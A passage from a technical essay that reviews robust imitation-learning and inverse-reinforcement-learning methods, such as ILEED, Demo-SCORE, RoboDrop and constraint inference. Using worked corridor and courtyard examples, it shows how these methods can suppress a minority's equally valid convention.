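RIL-Co isn't given a set of non-expert demonstrations, so it uses its classifier's own judgements to identify data that is probably non-expert, a technique called pseudo-labelling. A classifier that learns from its own judgements can become overconfident in its mistakes, so RIL-Co splits the demonstrations into two halves and trains a classifier on each. Each classifier picks the lowest-scoring state-action pairs in its own half, and the other classifier learns from them as suspected non-expert data.

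The classifiers in the corridor example only receive the direction of each pass, left or right. Once they start flagging rightward passes as suspect, they also flag the ones left-keepers make by mistake. The policy would then probably pass left all the time instead of 95% of the time. The theorem gives 95% only because it assumes the policy is always a blend of the two groups' behaviour. A policy that can pass right at any rate gets more reward by never doing so.

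Tangkaratt and colleagues call a policy non-expert if it earns less reward on average than the expert policy, under a reward function that is not given to the program. If the reward in the corridor is for passing without a collision, and both sides work equally well, then neither group is non-expert and the theorem doesn't apply. RIL-Co would still run, and it would treat the right-keepers as non-expert. A company that uses it assumes that the most common behaviour in the data earns more reward under the unknown function.

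The assumption was true in Tangkaratt and colleagues' experiments, which used four simulated robots that learn to run or walk. The researchers trained policies using the real reward functions and saved six versions of each. The best version supplied the expert data, and the five weaker ones supplied the non-expert data. When the non-expert share was roughly 20%, 30% or 40%, RIL-Co outperformed all the methods they compared it with. With purely expert data, a standard method without RIL-Co's protection tended to do better than RIL-Co. These results support RIL-Co as a defence against bad demonstrators, but the experiments did not include a minority that was as good as the majority.

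### Copying the median batch

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, make behavioural cloning robust without a classifier. They allow an adversary to replace any share ε of the recorded pairs, as long as ε is below one half. To stop a few terrible examples from dominating the average loss, they use a method based on the median of means:

1. Divide the recorded pairs at random into batches of equal size.
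2. Compute the policy's average log loss in each batch.
3. Adjust the policy to lower the loss of the median batch, then divide the data again and repeat.

The analysed version compares the policy with a rival policy in each batch and takes the median difference, but it gives the same answers in the corridor. Each batch may contain at most 1/(3ε) pairs, so at least two thirds of the batches contain no corrupted pairs and the median should reflect good data.

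If the company allows for 20% corruption, the limit is 1.67, so each batch holds a single pass. For a policy that passes left with probability p, 77% of the batches have a loss of −ln p and 23% have a loss of −ln(1 − p). The median loss is always −ln p, because more than half of the batches hold leftward passes. This median is lowest when p is 1, so the robot always goes left. The rightward passes then have an infinite loss, but this doesn't affect the median.

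If the company allows for less corruption, the batches can be larger. The table assumes plenty of data and the largest permitted batch.

| Corruption allowed for | Passes per batch | Median batch | Policy goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1 left | 100% |
| 10% | 3 | 2 left, 1 right | 67% |
| 5% | 6 | 5 left, 1 right | 83% |

The policy copies the mix of passes in the median batch. With three passes per batch, the robot goes right more often than under plain imitation, because a batch of three can't contain exactly 23% rightward passes. The right-keepers' influence therefore depends partly on how their share rounds within a batch. Trimming at least removes more of their passes whenever the designer asks for more protection.

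The method performed well when data really was corrupted. On a simulated one-legged hopping robot, ordinary behavioural cloning got much worse as the share of corrupted data rose, while Liu, Tang and colleagues' method performed nearly as well with 20% corruption as ordinary cloning did with none. They also proved that the learned policy stays close to the expert's, to within an error that grows with ε. But the batches mix everyone's passes together, so the method can't track individuals.

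### Weighting whole demonstrations by entropy

*Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* keeps each demonstration intact and learns a weight between 0 and 1 for it. The weights must add up to M, the number of demonstrations that the designer is willing to trust. For any set of weights, the program finds the most random policy that still matches the weighted demonstrations on chosen features, such as how often they go left. It then looks for the weights that make this policy as predictable as possible. It measures randomness by entropy, which for the corridor is

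H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The reasoning is that bad demonstrations add random-looking information and so raise the entropy.

Suppose each person's record counts as one demonstration and M is 80. Weighting everyone equally produces a policy that goes left 77% of the time, with an entropy of 0.54. If the left-keepers get full weight and the right-keepers get none, the policy goes left 95% of the time and its entropy falls to 0.20, so the program drops all twenty right-keepers.

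However, a policy that goes right 95% of the time also has an entropy of 0.20. The right-keepers are just as predictable as the left-keepers, and the entropy rises only when the program mixes the two groups. If M were 20, the program could equally well keep twenty left-keepers or all twenty right-keepers. With a larger M, there are too few right-keepers to use up the total weight, so the program keeps the left-keepers.

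The method is unusual because it distinguishes consistent behaviour from scattered mistakes. In tests where an agent crosses a five-by-five grid, it could pick out random demonstrations even when they outnumbered the correct ones, but it could not do the same with systematically wrong demonstrations. On two standard control tasks, the method and all its competitors learned policies close to random once most demonstrations were systematically wrong. Entropy can therefore help to show that a group has a settled habit, but not which of two settled habits is correct.

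### The case for filtering robot demonstrations

Much of the recent work on robot arms concerns curation, which means choosing the demonstrations to train on. People often record these demonstrations by steering an arm remotely, and some of the recordings are clumsy. A filter that scores demonstrations by their agreement with other data can penalize a harmless minority convention, while a filter that scores them by task outcome doesn't, because the convention reduces agreement without affecting the outcome.

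*Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called Demo-SCORE, which judges outcomes. The other three methods judge agreement with other data. *Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) and *RoboDrop* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compare each demonstration with a small set of trusted ones. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models* (Chen, Yong and Sun, 2025) compares records with the rest of the data and rewrites many of the unusual ones. The table shows how often the robot succeeded in some of their tests.

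| Method | Task | Comparison | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo-SCORE | Putting a square nut on a peg (simulated) | 79.9% without filtering | 94.4% |
| Quality over Quantity | Grasping a banana (real) | 56.7% with the best competing filter | 86.7% |
| RoboDrop | Four tasks, such as stacking cups (real) | 35% without filtering | 63.75% |
| Diffusion restoration | Lifting an object to a target (simulated) | 44.4% without restoration | 90.5% |

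These gains are large, and they depend on which episodes are removed, not just on how many. In a separate set of simulated tasks, Xu and colleagues shifted the actions in a tenth of the episodes by two seconds. Removing the lowest-scoring tenth raised the success rate from 84.0% to 91.6%, while removing a random tenth gave 83.4%.

In the tests of the three agreement filters, most of the data to be removed were bad. Forty of the 100 banana demonstrations were failed grasps. For each of RoboDrop's real tasks, non-experts recorded 20 of the 100 episodes, and many of those contained fumbled grasps and needless movements. Chen, Yong and Sun added random noise themselves. Filtering is sensible for data like these, but the experiments don't show what happens to a minority that performs the task equally well in another way.

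### Judging demonstrations by outcomes

Demo-SCORE begins with demonstrations that all succeeded. It trains a policy on the full set and has the robot try the task at several stages of training. A small classifier then learns to predict from the robot's joint positions whether an attempt will succeed. Demo-SCORE applies this classifier to the human demonstrations and drops those whose predicted success is below the average for the robot's attempts.

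The method can therefore remove a technique that works for people but not for the robot. In a task that involved picking up a strawberry, it tended to discard demonstrations that approached the fruit from above instead of from the side. Filtering raised success rates by an average of nearly 30 percentage points across four real tasks.

Chen, Lessing and colleagues also tested an alternative that gives less weight to demonstrations with a high training loss, much as trimming does. It achieved 79.2% on the square-nut task, no better than using all the data, but it helped on another task. This suggests that an unusual technique isn't necessarily unreliable.

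In the corridor, the passes that Demo-SCORE drops would depend on the people the robot meets. Suppose an attempt succeeds when the robot and the other person both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right. If the robot practises with the people from the recordings, its leftward attempts succeed 77% of the time and its rightward attempts 23% of the time. Demo-SCORE would then drop the rightward passes because they get in most people's way. If the robot practised with people who keep right, Demo-SCORE would drop the leftward passes instead.

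If the robot only had to pass people who were standing still, passing on either side would work equally well, but one side would probably do slightly better in the trials by chance. Because the threshold is an average, the classifier could then score every pass on the other side below it. Chen, Lessing and colleagues reduce this risk by checking the classifier against attempts from a different stage of training, but some risk remains because the number of trials is limited. Chance could remove the majority's convention as easily as the minority's.

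The filter poses an additional risk to rare techniques. Chen, Lessing and colleagues note that a robot may perform a technique badly because the data contain too few examples of it. The filter would then remove those examples, even if more of them would have solved the problem. The researchers recommend the method for the final stage of training, when the aim is reliability on one task, rather than earlier stages, when variety may be useful.

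### Judging demonstrations by agreement

Lee et al. and Xu et al. both measure agreement through gradients. The gradient of an example shows how training on it would change the policy. In the corridor, a leftward pass pushes the policy left and a rightward pass pushes it right. Two examples have a similarity of 1 if they push in the same direction and −1 if they push in opposite directions.

Lee and colleagues score each recorded moment by its similarity to the closest match in the trusted set, then average the scores over the whole demonstration. They use the closest match because a task has different stages, and a trusted example of reaching is little help in judging grasping. This choice could also protect a minority. If the trusted set contained a single rightward pass, every rightward pass in the data would have a perfect match and score 1. A trusted set of ten passes drawn at random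 from everyone would include at least one rightward pass 93% of the time. If all ten came from left-keepers, who pass on the right only by mistake, the chance would be 40%.

RoboDrop compares each moment with an average of the ten most similar trusted moments. If left-keepers recorded the trusted passes, this average would almost certainly point left, and every rightward pass would score −1. In its real tests, RoboDrop used ten expert episodes as the trusted set and removed 18 of the other 90. With the same numbers in the corridor, all 18 removed passes would be rightward, and about 15 of them would be right-keepers' habitual passes.

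RoboDrop also has an automatic version, for designers who don't know how much bad data they have. It checks whether the scores form one cluster or two, and if two, removes the episodes that clearly belong to the lower one. This version did even better on the real robots, succeeding 67.5% of the time. But two conventions would also produce two clusters, and the more consistently each group of demonstrators followed its convention, the more clearly the clusters would separate.

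In both methods, the important decision is which demonstrations to trust, and somebody makes it before any scoring. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this may take expert effort, which they regard as the main remaining limitation. The company could also use this choice to include right-keepers on purpose. That should work with Lee and colleagues' closest match, but it is less certain to work with RoboDrop, because leftward and rightward passes would partly cancel in the average.

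The trusted examples can also come from the robot's own attempts. Lee and colleagues had a robot try to open a cabinet 20 times, and it succeeded five times. They then favoured demonstrations resembling the successes and penalised those resembling the failures. Outcomes therefore determine which examples are trusted, but the filter still scores each demonstration by resemblance.

### Rewriting unusual demonstrations

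Chen, Yong and Sun try to repair suspicious data instead of discarding them. Their method compresses the recorded situations and actions with autoencoders and ranks them separately by local outlier factor. It labels the more ordinary half as clean, explicitly assuming that at least half of the data are good. A diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise step by step, then learns from the clean pairs how situations and actions go together. If only the action in a pair looks suspicious, the model can generate a replacement that suits the situation, and a second model does the reverse when only the situation looks suspicious. If both look suspicious, the method drops the pair.

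In Chen, Yong and Sun's tests, the robot did best with 50% of the data labelled clean, lifting the object 90.5% of the time. It succeeded 53.8% of the time with 90% labelled clean, presumably because too much noise remained, and only 3.0% with 30%. The method has two safeguards for unusual but useful data. The first is the local outlier factor, chosen partly because some rare actions, such as closing the gripper, are essential. The second leaves a suspicious record alone if it appears to contain little noise.

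These safeguards might protect the right-keepers, who form their own cluster. But if the method flagged a rightward pass as very noisy, the diffusion model would probably replace it with a leftward one, since most of the clean passes it learned from go left. The dataset would contain a leftward pass that never happened. Trimming leaves a gap that the company could notice by comparing the data before and after, but a rewritten record looks like ordinary evidence for the majority's convention.

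### Asking people for compatible demonstrations

A company can also influence the data before anyone records them. *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (2022) describes a measure of how well a person's demonstrations fit the robot's existing policy. An interface uses this measure to give new demonstrators detailed feedback, so that they provide compatible demonstrations. In studies with two simulated environments and a real robot arm, five demonstrations collected this way raised the success rate by up to 25 percentage points.

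This approach measures agreement with an existing policy, so the people who demonstrate first have a lasting advantage. If the company had already trained its robot on left-keepers, the interface would encourage a right-keeper to pass on the left. Unlike a filter, the interface would at least show the person that their demonstration differs from the robot's policy, and they could object. But if they went along with it, their convention would never enter the data, and nobody could later recover it by adjusting a threshold or adding group labels.

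## Inferring how competent each demonstrator is

The filters described so far decide which recordings to keep. Another approach keeps everybody's data and estimates how competent each person is, which requires knowing who recorded each demonstration. In the corridor, the best-known method of this kind gives the twenty people who always pass on the right the same score as people who choose a side at random, even though their consistency is visible in the data.

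### One policy and a score for each person

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues introduced this method, ILEED, in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*. They borrowed the idea from models that estimate how reliably annotators label images. ILEED learns a single shared policy π, which is supposed to be the best way of doing the task, and an expertise score ρ for each demonstrator, which measures how closely that person follows the shared policy. When people choose from a fixed list of actions A, ILEED assumes that person i takes action a in situation s with probability

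π_i(a|s) = ρ_i π(a|s) + (1 − ρ_i)/|A|,

where |A| is the number of actions. A person with a score of 1 follows the shared policy exactly, and a person with a score of 0 picks any action with equal probability. Someone with a score of 0.5 acts as if they tossed a coin each time to decide between the policy and a random action.

Training looks for the shared policy and scores that together minimise the average log loss on the recorded actions. The robot then uses only the shared policy. If every score is fixed at 1, ILEED becomes ordinary behavioural cloning. A lower score reduces a person's influence on the shared policy, because the model attributes some of their actions to chance.

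ILEED did better than competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, improving the final reward by 7% on average and by up to 60%. In one simulated test, an agent had to cross a grid without hitting obstacles. One of the ten demonstrators was competent, and the other nine acted almost entirely at random. ILEED earned a reward of 0.91 out of 1, while behavioural cloning earned 0.18. Another test used recordings of six people steering a robot arm to place a square nut on a rod. Across seven subsets of the recordings, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for the strongest competing imitation method, although the two tied at 78.0% when they used all the data.

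Beliaev, Shih and colleagues also compared the scores with known skill by dividing online chess players into five groups by rating. ILEED ranked the groups correctly from their endgame moves alone, with scores rising from 0.9207 for the weakest group to 0.9329 for the strongest.

In all these tests the demonstrators differed in skill, so those who departed from the best policy were generally worse at the task. ILEED's theoretical guarantees also assume that every demonstrator fits the formula above. The right-keepers don't fit it, because no score between 0 and 1 can turn a policy that goes left 95% of the time into one that goes left 5% of the time.

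### Why the right-keepers score zero

If the shared policy goes left with probability p, the formula implies that person i goes left with probability ½ + ρ_i(p − ½). When p is above one half, this probability is at least one half for every possible score. The right-keepers go left only 5% of the time, so the closest fit for them is a score of 0, which gives a probability of exactly one half.

Training can reach this result in one round. Suppose everybody starts with a score of 1, so the shared policy goes left 77% of the time. When the program adjusts the scores, the left-keepers stay at 1 and the right-keepers drop to 0. People with a score of 0 have no influence on the shared policy, so the program now fits it to the left-keepers alone. The policy then goes left 95% of the time, and another round changes neither it nor the scores.

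The table compares this solution with three others by average log-likelihood per pass. Values closer to zero mean a better fit.

| Solution | Left-keepers | Right-keepers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores 1, policy goes left 77% | −0.322 | −1.409 | −0.539 |
| Right-keepers score 0, policy goes left 95% | −0.199 | −0.693 | −0.297 |
| Left-keepers score 0, policy goes right 95% | −0.693 | −0.199 | −0.594 |
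| A separate policy for each group | −0.199 | −0.199 | −0.199 |

Giving the right-keepers a score of 0 fits much better than treating everyone as an expert. It even fits the right-keepers' own passes better, because "at random" is closer to what they do than "usually left". A designer who compared only the first two rows would reasonably conclude that ILEED had improved the model. The last row shows how much of the pattern ILEED still misses, because ILEED cannot produce that row from a single shared policy.

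The outcome in the third row is also stable. If the starting policy leans right, the left-keepers' scores fall to 0 and training can get stuck there. In their simulated tests, Beliaev, Shih and colleagues guarded against bad starting points by training 20 times and keeping the run with the highest likelihood. In the corridor, that precaution would select the larger group's convention, even if the groups were split 51 to 49. ILEED has no stated expert-majority assumption, but here it behaves as if it had one.

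A group can score as competent without being a majority if everyone else is inconsistent. If the other eighty people chose sides by tossing a coin, the shared policy would go right 95% of the time, and the same twenty right-keepers would score 1. This is also how ILEED could learn from one competent demonstrator among ten. The right-keepers' score therefore depends on whether a larger group has the opposite habit, even though they behave the same way in both cases.

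A score of 0 also doesn't distinguish between someone who goes left exactly half the time, someone who leans slightly right and someone who almost never goes left. The company could tell them apart by checking how predictable each person is. No policy can achieve a better fit than −0.693 for a coin-tosser, but a right-keeper's fit would improve to −0.199 under a policy fitted to them alone.

The robot might also end up going left more often than the left-keepers do. A policy that always goes left, combined with a score of 0.9, gives the correct rate for a left-keeper, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × ½ = 95%. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues acknowledge that different combinations of policy and scores can fit equally well. With limited data, chance determines which combination fits best. If each person records 20 passes, about 29 of the 80 left-keepers will, by chance, never go right, and only a policy that always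 goes left can match their records exactly. ILEED can outperform its best demonstrator by removing slips in this way.

### More than two actions

A random walker with only two options goes right half the time, so random choice describes a right-keeper tolerably well. It describes a right-keeper much worse if the list of actions also includes stopping, turning round and other things that nobody in the recordings does. With K actions, a score of 0 gives each of a right-keeper's passes a log-likelihood of −ln K, and the average for everyone is −0.159 − 0.2 ln K. Treating everybody as an expert gives an average of −0.539, which is worse than the −0.517 for six actions but better than the −0.548 for seven.

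With seven or more actions, the best-fitting solution gives all 100 people a score of 1, and the robot goes left 77% of the time, as it would under plain imitation. A smaller minority would need more actions to avoid a score of 0. If only five of the 100 people kept right, seven actions would not be enough. The same effect may help explain why all the chess scores were above 0.92, since even weak players' moves are far from random.

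ILEED has another version for continuous actions, such as how far to step sideways. Its shared policy is a mixture of Gaussians, or bell curves, each with its own centre, width and weight. A low expertise score widens all the curves by the same factor but doesn't change their centres or weights.

This version can keep both conventions. Suppose people pass half a metre to the left or right of the corridor's centre line, with a spread of ten centimetres around each position. A model that can use two curves fits best with one on each side, weighted 77% and 23%. The average log-likelihood is then 0.34 (it can be positive for continuous actions). With a single curve and a lower score for the right-keepers, it is only −0.26.

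With two curves, the scores depend on how precisely people walk, so the right-keepers score as highly as the left-keepers. But everyone shares the same weights, so the model predicts that each right-keeper will usually go left. The robot switches sides unpredictably, as it does under plain imitation.

### Scores that depend on the situation

ILEED can also give a person different scores in different situations:

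ρ(s, i) = σ(f(s) · ω_i).

Here f(s) is a list of numbers describing which skills matter in situation s, and ω_i is a matching list of how good person i is at each skill. The dot product is high when the person is good at the skills the situation calls for, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The program learns both lists from the data.

In the corridor example, scoring demonstrators separately for each type of situation could reduce how much of the right-keepers' data the model discards. Suppose half of the recorded actions are passes and half are door openings, with two possible actions in each case. Everyone opens doors the same way 95% of the time. The right-keepers then agree with the majority's policy 95% of the time at doors and 5% of the time when passing, or 50% overall. That is the rate expected by chance, so a single score would be 0, and the model would ignore everything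 the right-keepers did at the doors. Separate scores could be 1 at the doors and 0 in the corridor. The model would then learn from the right-keepers where they agreed with the majority, but their convention would still have no influence.

Situation-dependent scores matter most when people have different strengths. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues had an agent complete three tasks in a row, using data from three demonstrators who were each skilled at one task and acted almost at random in the others. ILEED earned a reward of 0.70, compared with 0.19 when each person had a single score. In the other three experiments, situation-dependent scores didn't improve performance, so the researchers used single scores.

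### Rationality and negative rationality

Inverse reinforcement learning often models imperfect people with a similar number, called a rationality parameter. In this model, a person chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(βr), where r is the action's reward and β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows, the person picks the best action more reliably.

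Suppose going right has a reward of 0 and going left has a reward of R, so that a person with rationality β goes left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βR)). If left-keepers have β = 1, R must be ln 19, or about 2.94, for them to go left 95% of the time. With that reward, any positive β makes a right-keeper more likely to go left than right. If β cannot be negative, the fit therefore gives right-keepers β = 0, and the average log-likelihood is −0.297, the same as in ILEED.

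If β can be negative, a value of −1 reproduces the right-keepers' behaviour exactly, and the fit is as good as with two separate policies. But the model now treats the right-keepers as people who reliably choose the worse side. The passes of these twenty people, which had no influence when their score was 0, therefore become evidence for the majority's reward. If the program already uses β = −1 for them and is inferring whether left or right has the advantage of 2.94, each rightward pass by a right-keeper multiplies the odds in favour of left by 19.

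The data alone cannot establish that the right-keepers are wrong. Reversing the sign of R and of every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so it could equally be the left-keepers who reliably choose the worse side. A designer could settle this by assuming that most people are rational, which would again favour the larger group.

### A personal bias for each demonstrator

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024) present IRLEED, a method that lets people differ in both rationality and reward. Person i acts on the reward r + ε_i, where r is shared and ε_i is a personal deviation, with a rationality β_i that cannot be negative. Beliaev and Pedarsani treat β_i as the person's precision and ε_i as a bias in what they believe the reward to be.

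This lets the model describe a right-keeper without resorting to randomness. If the shared reward favours left by 2.94, a deviation of 5.89 towards the right reverses the preference, and the model fits everyone perfectly. But behaviour depends only on the sum of the shared reward and the deviation, so the model could fit just as well with no shared reward and a separate reward for each person. To prevent this, Beliaev and Pedarsani penalise the squared deviations, assuming that each person's reward differs only slightly from the shared one.

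The outcome in the corridor depends on how strong that penalty is. If it is strong enough to rule out deviations, the right-keepers' precision falls to 0 and a robot trained on the shared reward goes left 95% of the time. If it is very weak and everyone's precision is held at 1, the shared reward is the average of the individual ones. This average favours left by 0.8 × 2.94 − 0.2 × 2.94 = 1.77, so the robot goes left 85% of the time. The right-keepers have some influence here, but the program still treats their preference as a bias and leaves it out of the robot's reward.

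Beliaev and Pedarsani tested IRLEED on a grid where they knew the true reward. Across 121 combinations of precision and bias, it performed 30.3% better on average than a standard method that pooled everyone's data. In one example, biased demonstrators visited a corner too often, so the standard method overestimated the corner's reward. IRLEED corrected the error. However, Beliaev and Pedarsani drew each demonstrator's deviations independently from a bell curve centred on zero, so the biases tended to cancel out, whereas the deviations of twenty people who share a convention all point the same way.

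### Reliability under sparse noise

Zheng, Liu and Ni took a related approach in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise* (2014). They gave each recorded action a reliability α between 0 and 1, which multiplies the action's long-run value just as β multiplies a reward. Sparse noise means that most demonstrations are highly reliable and a few are badly wrong. They express this as a prior, an assumption about α made before seeing the data, by writing α = exp(−γ²) and giving γ a Laplace distribution. This distribution has a sharp peak at 0, where α is 1, and long tails that allow α to come close to 0. The program alternates between estimating the reliabilities and re-estimating the reward, and actions with low α have little effect on the reward estimate.

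The method can assign a reliability to each action or, as in Zheng and colleagues' experiments, to each whole trajectory. The choice matters for the right-keepers. Under the reward that suits the left-keepers, a single rightward pass has a probability of 5% if α is 1 and 50% if α is 0, a ratio of ten. The prior may offset some of this difference. But for a record of 20 passes, 19 of them to the right, the ratio is about 5 × 10¹⁸, which would outweigh any reasonable prior. The more consistently someone follows the minority convention, and the longer the recording, the more confidently the program marks that person as unreliable.

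### Rewards that nearly suit everyone

ILEED, IRLEED and Zheng and colleagues' method all look for the model that makes the recorded behaviour most probable. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, object that this tends to assign a high reward to whatever people do often, even when it isn't the best option. Their own method starts with all possible rewards and rules some out. For each demonstrator k, the designer declares a bound ε_k on how far that person's average reward can fall short of the best possible. The program keeps only the rewards under which everyone stays within their bound:

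SubOpt(r, d_k) ≤ ε_k for every k,

where d_k describes how often person k takes each action in each situation, and SubOpt is the shortfall under reward r.

This treats the right-keepers very differently. Suppose the rewards for left and right add up to 1, and the company declares that nobody falls short by more than 0.05. If left is better by D, a right-keeper loses D 95% of the time, so 0.95D is at most 0.05 and D is at most about 0.053. The left-keepers impose the same limit in the other direction. The remaining rewards therefore make the two sides almost equally good, which is correct. The number of people on each side doesn't matter, so a single right-keeper would have the same effect as twenty.

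The program favours the majority again when it has to choose one reward from this set. Kim and colleagues choose the reward that maximises the gap between the average demonstrator and a poor baseline, such as a random policy. The average demonstrator goes left 77% of the time, so the program selects the reward that favours left by the full 0.053. A robot that maximises that reward always goes left, however small the advantage. This rule is meant to avoid rewards that treat everything as equal, because they usually provide no guidance. In the corridor, the correct reward does treat both directions as equal, and the company could find that reward by inspecting the whole set before choosing.

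The method also assumes that all the demonstrators share one true reward and that the declared bounds do not exclude it. If the company declared that the right-keepers might fall short by as much as 0.95, their behaviour would no longer rule out any reward that favours left. If each group really preferred its own side, the rewards that nearly suit everyone would represent neither group's preference. Kim and colleagues' program does not learn the bounds from the data, so they suggest that a designer who doesn't know the bounds start with loose ones and gradually tighten them while monitoring performance.

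In one of their experiments, demonstrators crossed a grid with 20 shortcuts, and each demonstrator knew only one. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, the best policy's shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a likelihood-based method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. With 20 demonstrators, only one knew each shortcut, so their method can learn from very rare behaviour. But the shortcuts were better than the usual routes, not just different. The likelihood-based method also assumed that all demonstrators had the same fixed level of rationality, so the experiment doesn't show how well ILEED or IRLEED would have done.

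### Tests with real demonstrators

None of these four papers tests demonstrators chosen for following different conventions. The claim that ILEED would give the right-keepers a score of 0 is therefore derived from its formula, and the other corridor results are also derivations. Two of the papers do include real people whose behaviour or recordings differed from the rest for reasons other than lack of skill.

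Beliaev and Pedarsani trained IRLEED on recordings of video games played by a computer program and by skilled people. In Space Invaders, the people averaged 1,801 points and the program 1,285. But the human recordings came from web browsers and had different colours and timing, so a policy trained on them alone scored only 123. Adding them to the program's recordings raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910, so unusual data from good players helped even though the data looked poor by themselves. The results don't include the precision that IRLEED assigned to each source, so it is unclear whether IRLEED rated the people as less competent than the program.

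Zheng and colleagues used the routes of taxis in Shenzhen to learn how drivers choose roads when carrying passengers. About 10% of their training routes came from vacant taxis or from drivers who were obviously taking detours. They treated the vacant taxis as anomalies for this purpose, although a driver looking for a passenger has a good reason to take a different route. Their method identified vacant taxis more accurately than two alternatives in data from four days, and it also predicted the routes of occupied taxis better.

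The taxi data are the closest match to the corridor example, because the program learned to disregard a minority, the vacant taxis, that was behaving purposefully. This was appropriate because vacant taxis have a different goal, and the researchers knew which taxis were vacant. The people who keep right in the corridor have the same goal as everyone else, and a low reliability score would not show whether someone has a different goal or pursues the same goal in a different way. A direct test would need two groups who perform a task equally well in different ways, and would have to report each person's score.

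## Inferring prohibitions when some people do what others avoid

Constraint inference, a relative of inverse reinforcement learning, treats a place or an action as forbidden if people avoid it more than their goals predict. A minority may have a practice that most people avoid, or a taboo against something that most people do. The best-known method of constraint inference preserves the practice but misses the taboo, and trimming the data first can lose both.

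### How a program infers a prohibition

A hard constraint is a prohibition that people never break. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer hard constraints from demonstrations, given a map of the environment and a reward that they assume is already known. Their model gives each possible trip the probability

P(trip) = e^R × I / Z.

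R is the trip's total reward. I is 1 if the trip breaks no prohibition and 0 otherwise. Z is the sum of e^R over all permitted trips, so that the probabilities add up to 1. A new prohibition removes trips from Z, which makes every remaining trip more probable. The program therefore looks for the prohibition that rules out trips with the highest total probability without ruling out any trip that somebody took.

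Forbidding everything that nobody did would fit the data best but be useless, so the program adds one prohibition at a time and stops when the next would improve the fit by less than a threshold. If people would otherwise enter a place on a share q of their trips, forbidding it raises the average log-likelihood by −ln(1 − q). With Scobee and Sastry's preferred threshold of 0.1, the program can detect a prohibition only if people would otherwise enter the place on at least about 10% of trips.

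Scobee and Sastry tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. Earlier recordings without the obstacle showed how people would otherwise have walked. The program detected the obstacle but also wrongly marked three other squares as forbidden. Everyone in this test had the same reason to avoid the same place.

### Eighty people avoid a courtyard

Suppose the company's robot has to travel between two buildings. It can cross a courtyard or go round it. Both routes are equally good, so people who don't object to crossing do so on half their trips. But the courtyard contains a memorial, and some people never walk over it. The company records ten trips by each of 100 people.

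If 80 people never cross the courtyard and the other 20 cross it half the time, the 1,000 trips include about 100 crossings. Forbidding the courtyard would raise the probability of each trip round it from ½ to 1 but lower the probability of each crossing to 0. The probability of the whole dataset is the product of these probabilities, so under a prohibition even one crossing would make it 0, and the program finds no prohibition.

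This protects the 20 people who cross, but it also makes real prohibitions easy to miss. If the courtyard were closed because its paving was unsafe, one distracted visitor who crossed it could keep the program from learning the prohibition. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that the program can learn a prohibition only if every demonstration respects it, and they hoped to relax this requirement in later work. Until then, a designer with messy data has a good reason to discard the outliers.

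Suppose the company fits a policy to all the trips and drops the 20 people with the highest average loss. The policy crosses 10% of the time, so someone who never crosses has an average loss of 0.11 and someone who crosses half the time has 1.20. The cut therefore removes everyone who crosses. The remaining 800 trips all go round the courtyard, so the program now forbids crossing it. Trimming lets the majority impose a prohibition that any one person could otherwise have prevented by crossing.

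The result also depends on the exact size of the cut. If 21 people crossed, one would remain after the cut, and the method would again infer no prohibition. Trimming individual trips can exclude the crossings of more people. Dropping a fifth of the trips removes 200, enough to erase every crossing by 40 people who use the courtyard freely.

### Twenty people avoid the courtyard

Now suppose that only 20 people never cross and the other 80 cross half the time. About 400 of the 1,000 trips are crossings, or 40% instead of the expected 50%. Hard inference finds no prohibition because hundreds of trips contradict one.

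Dropping the 20 people with the highest loss doesn't help. A policy fitted to all the trips goes round 60% of the time, so they are the people who happened to cross most often. The other 60 people who cross are still in the data, so the crossing rate falls only to about a third. An outlier detector that compares each person with the average would remove the 20 people who never cross, which also loses the taboo.

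| | 80 people avoid the courtyard | 20 people avoid the courtyard |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trips that cross | 10% | 40% |
| Hard inference on all the data | No prohibition | No prohibition |
| Hard inference after dropping 20 people by loss | Courtyard forbidden | No prohibition |

A much heavier cut would have the opposite effect. If the company dropped 40% of the trips, the program would remove all 400 crossings and apply the minority's taboo to everyone. This would happen because most trips go around the courtyard, even though 80 of the 100 people cross it.

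Individual records are far better evidence of the taboo than the pooled rate. Someone with no objection, who crosses the courtyard on half of trips, has a (½)¹⁰ chance of avoiding it ten times in a row, or about 1 in 1,000. Among 80 such people, the expected number with this record is 0.08, so 20 such records need another explanation. The evidence would be weaker for a place that people rarely need to enter. If people with no objection crossed the courtyard on only one trip in ten, 35% of them would avoid it ten times in a row by chance, and it would take 66 trips for that chance to fall to 1 in 1,000.

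These calculations also require a reliable estimate of how people would behave without the taboo. Scobee and Sastry could record volunteers before placing the obstacle, but the company may have no recordings from before the memorial. If it used the behaviour of the same 100 people as its baseline, the baseline would already reflect the taboo. With 80 people avoiding the courtyard, the baseline crossing rate would be 10%, and a person who never crossed would look normal.

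### Limits on average behaviour

A hard constraint applies a limit to every trip, whereas a soft constraint applies it only to the average over all trips. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, give the example of a limit of three units of energy, which a single trip can exceed under a soft constraint if the average stays within it. They argue that hard constraints are inadequate where chance affects the outcome, because even a careful person can rarely reduce the risk of a violation to zero. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, instead account for chance by extending the maximum-likelihood method to uncertain environments and estimating how much risk people tolerate.

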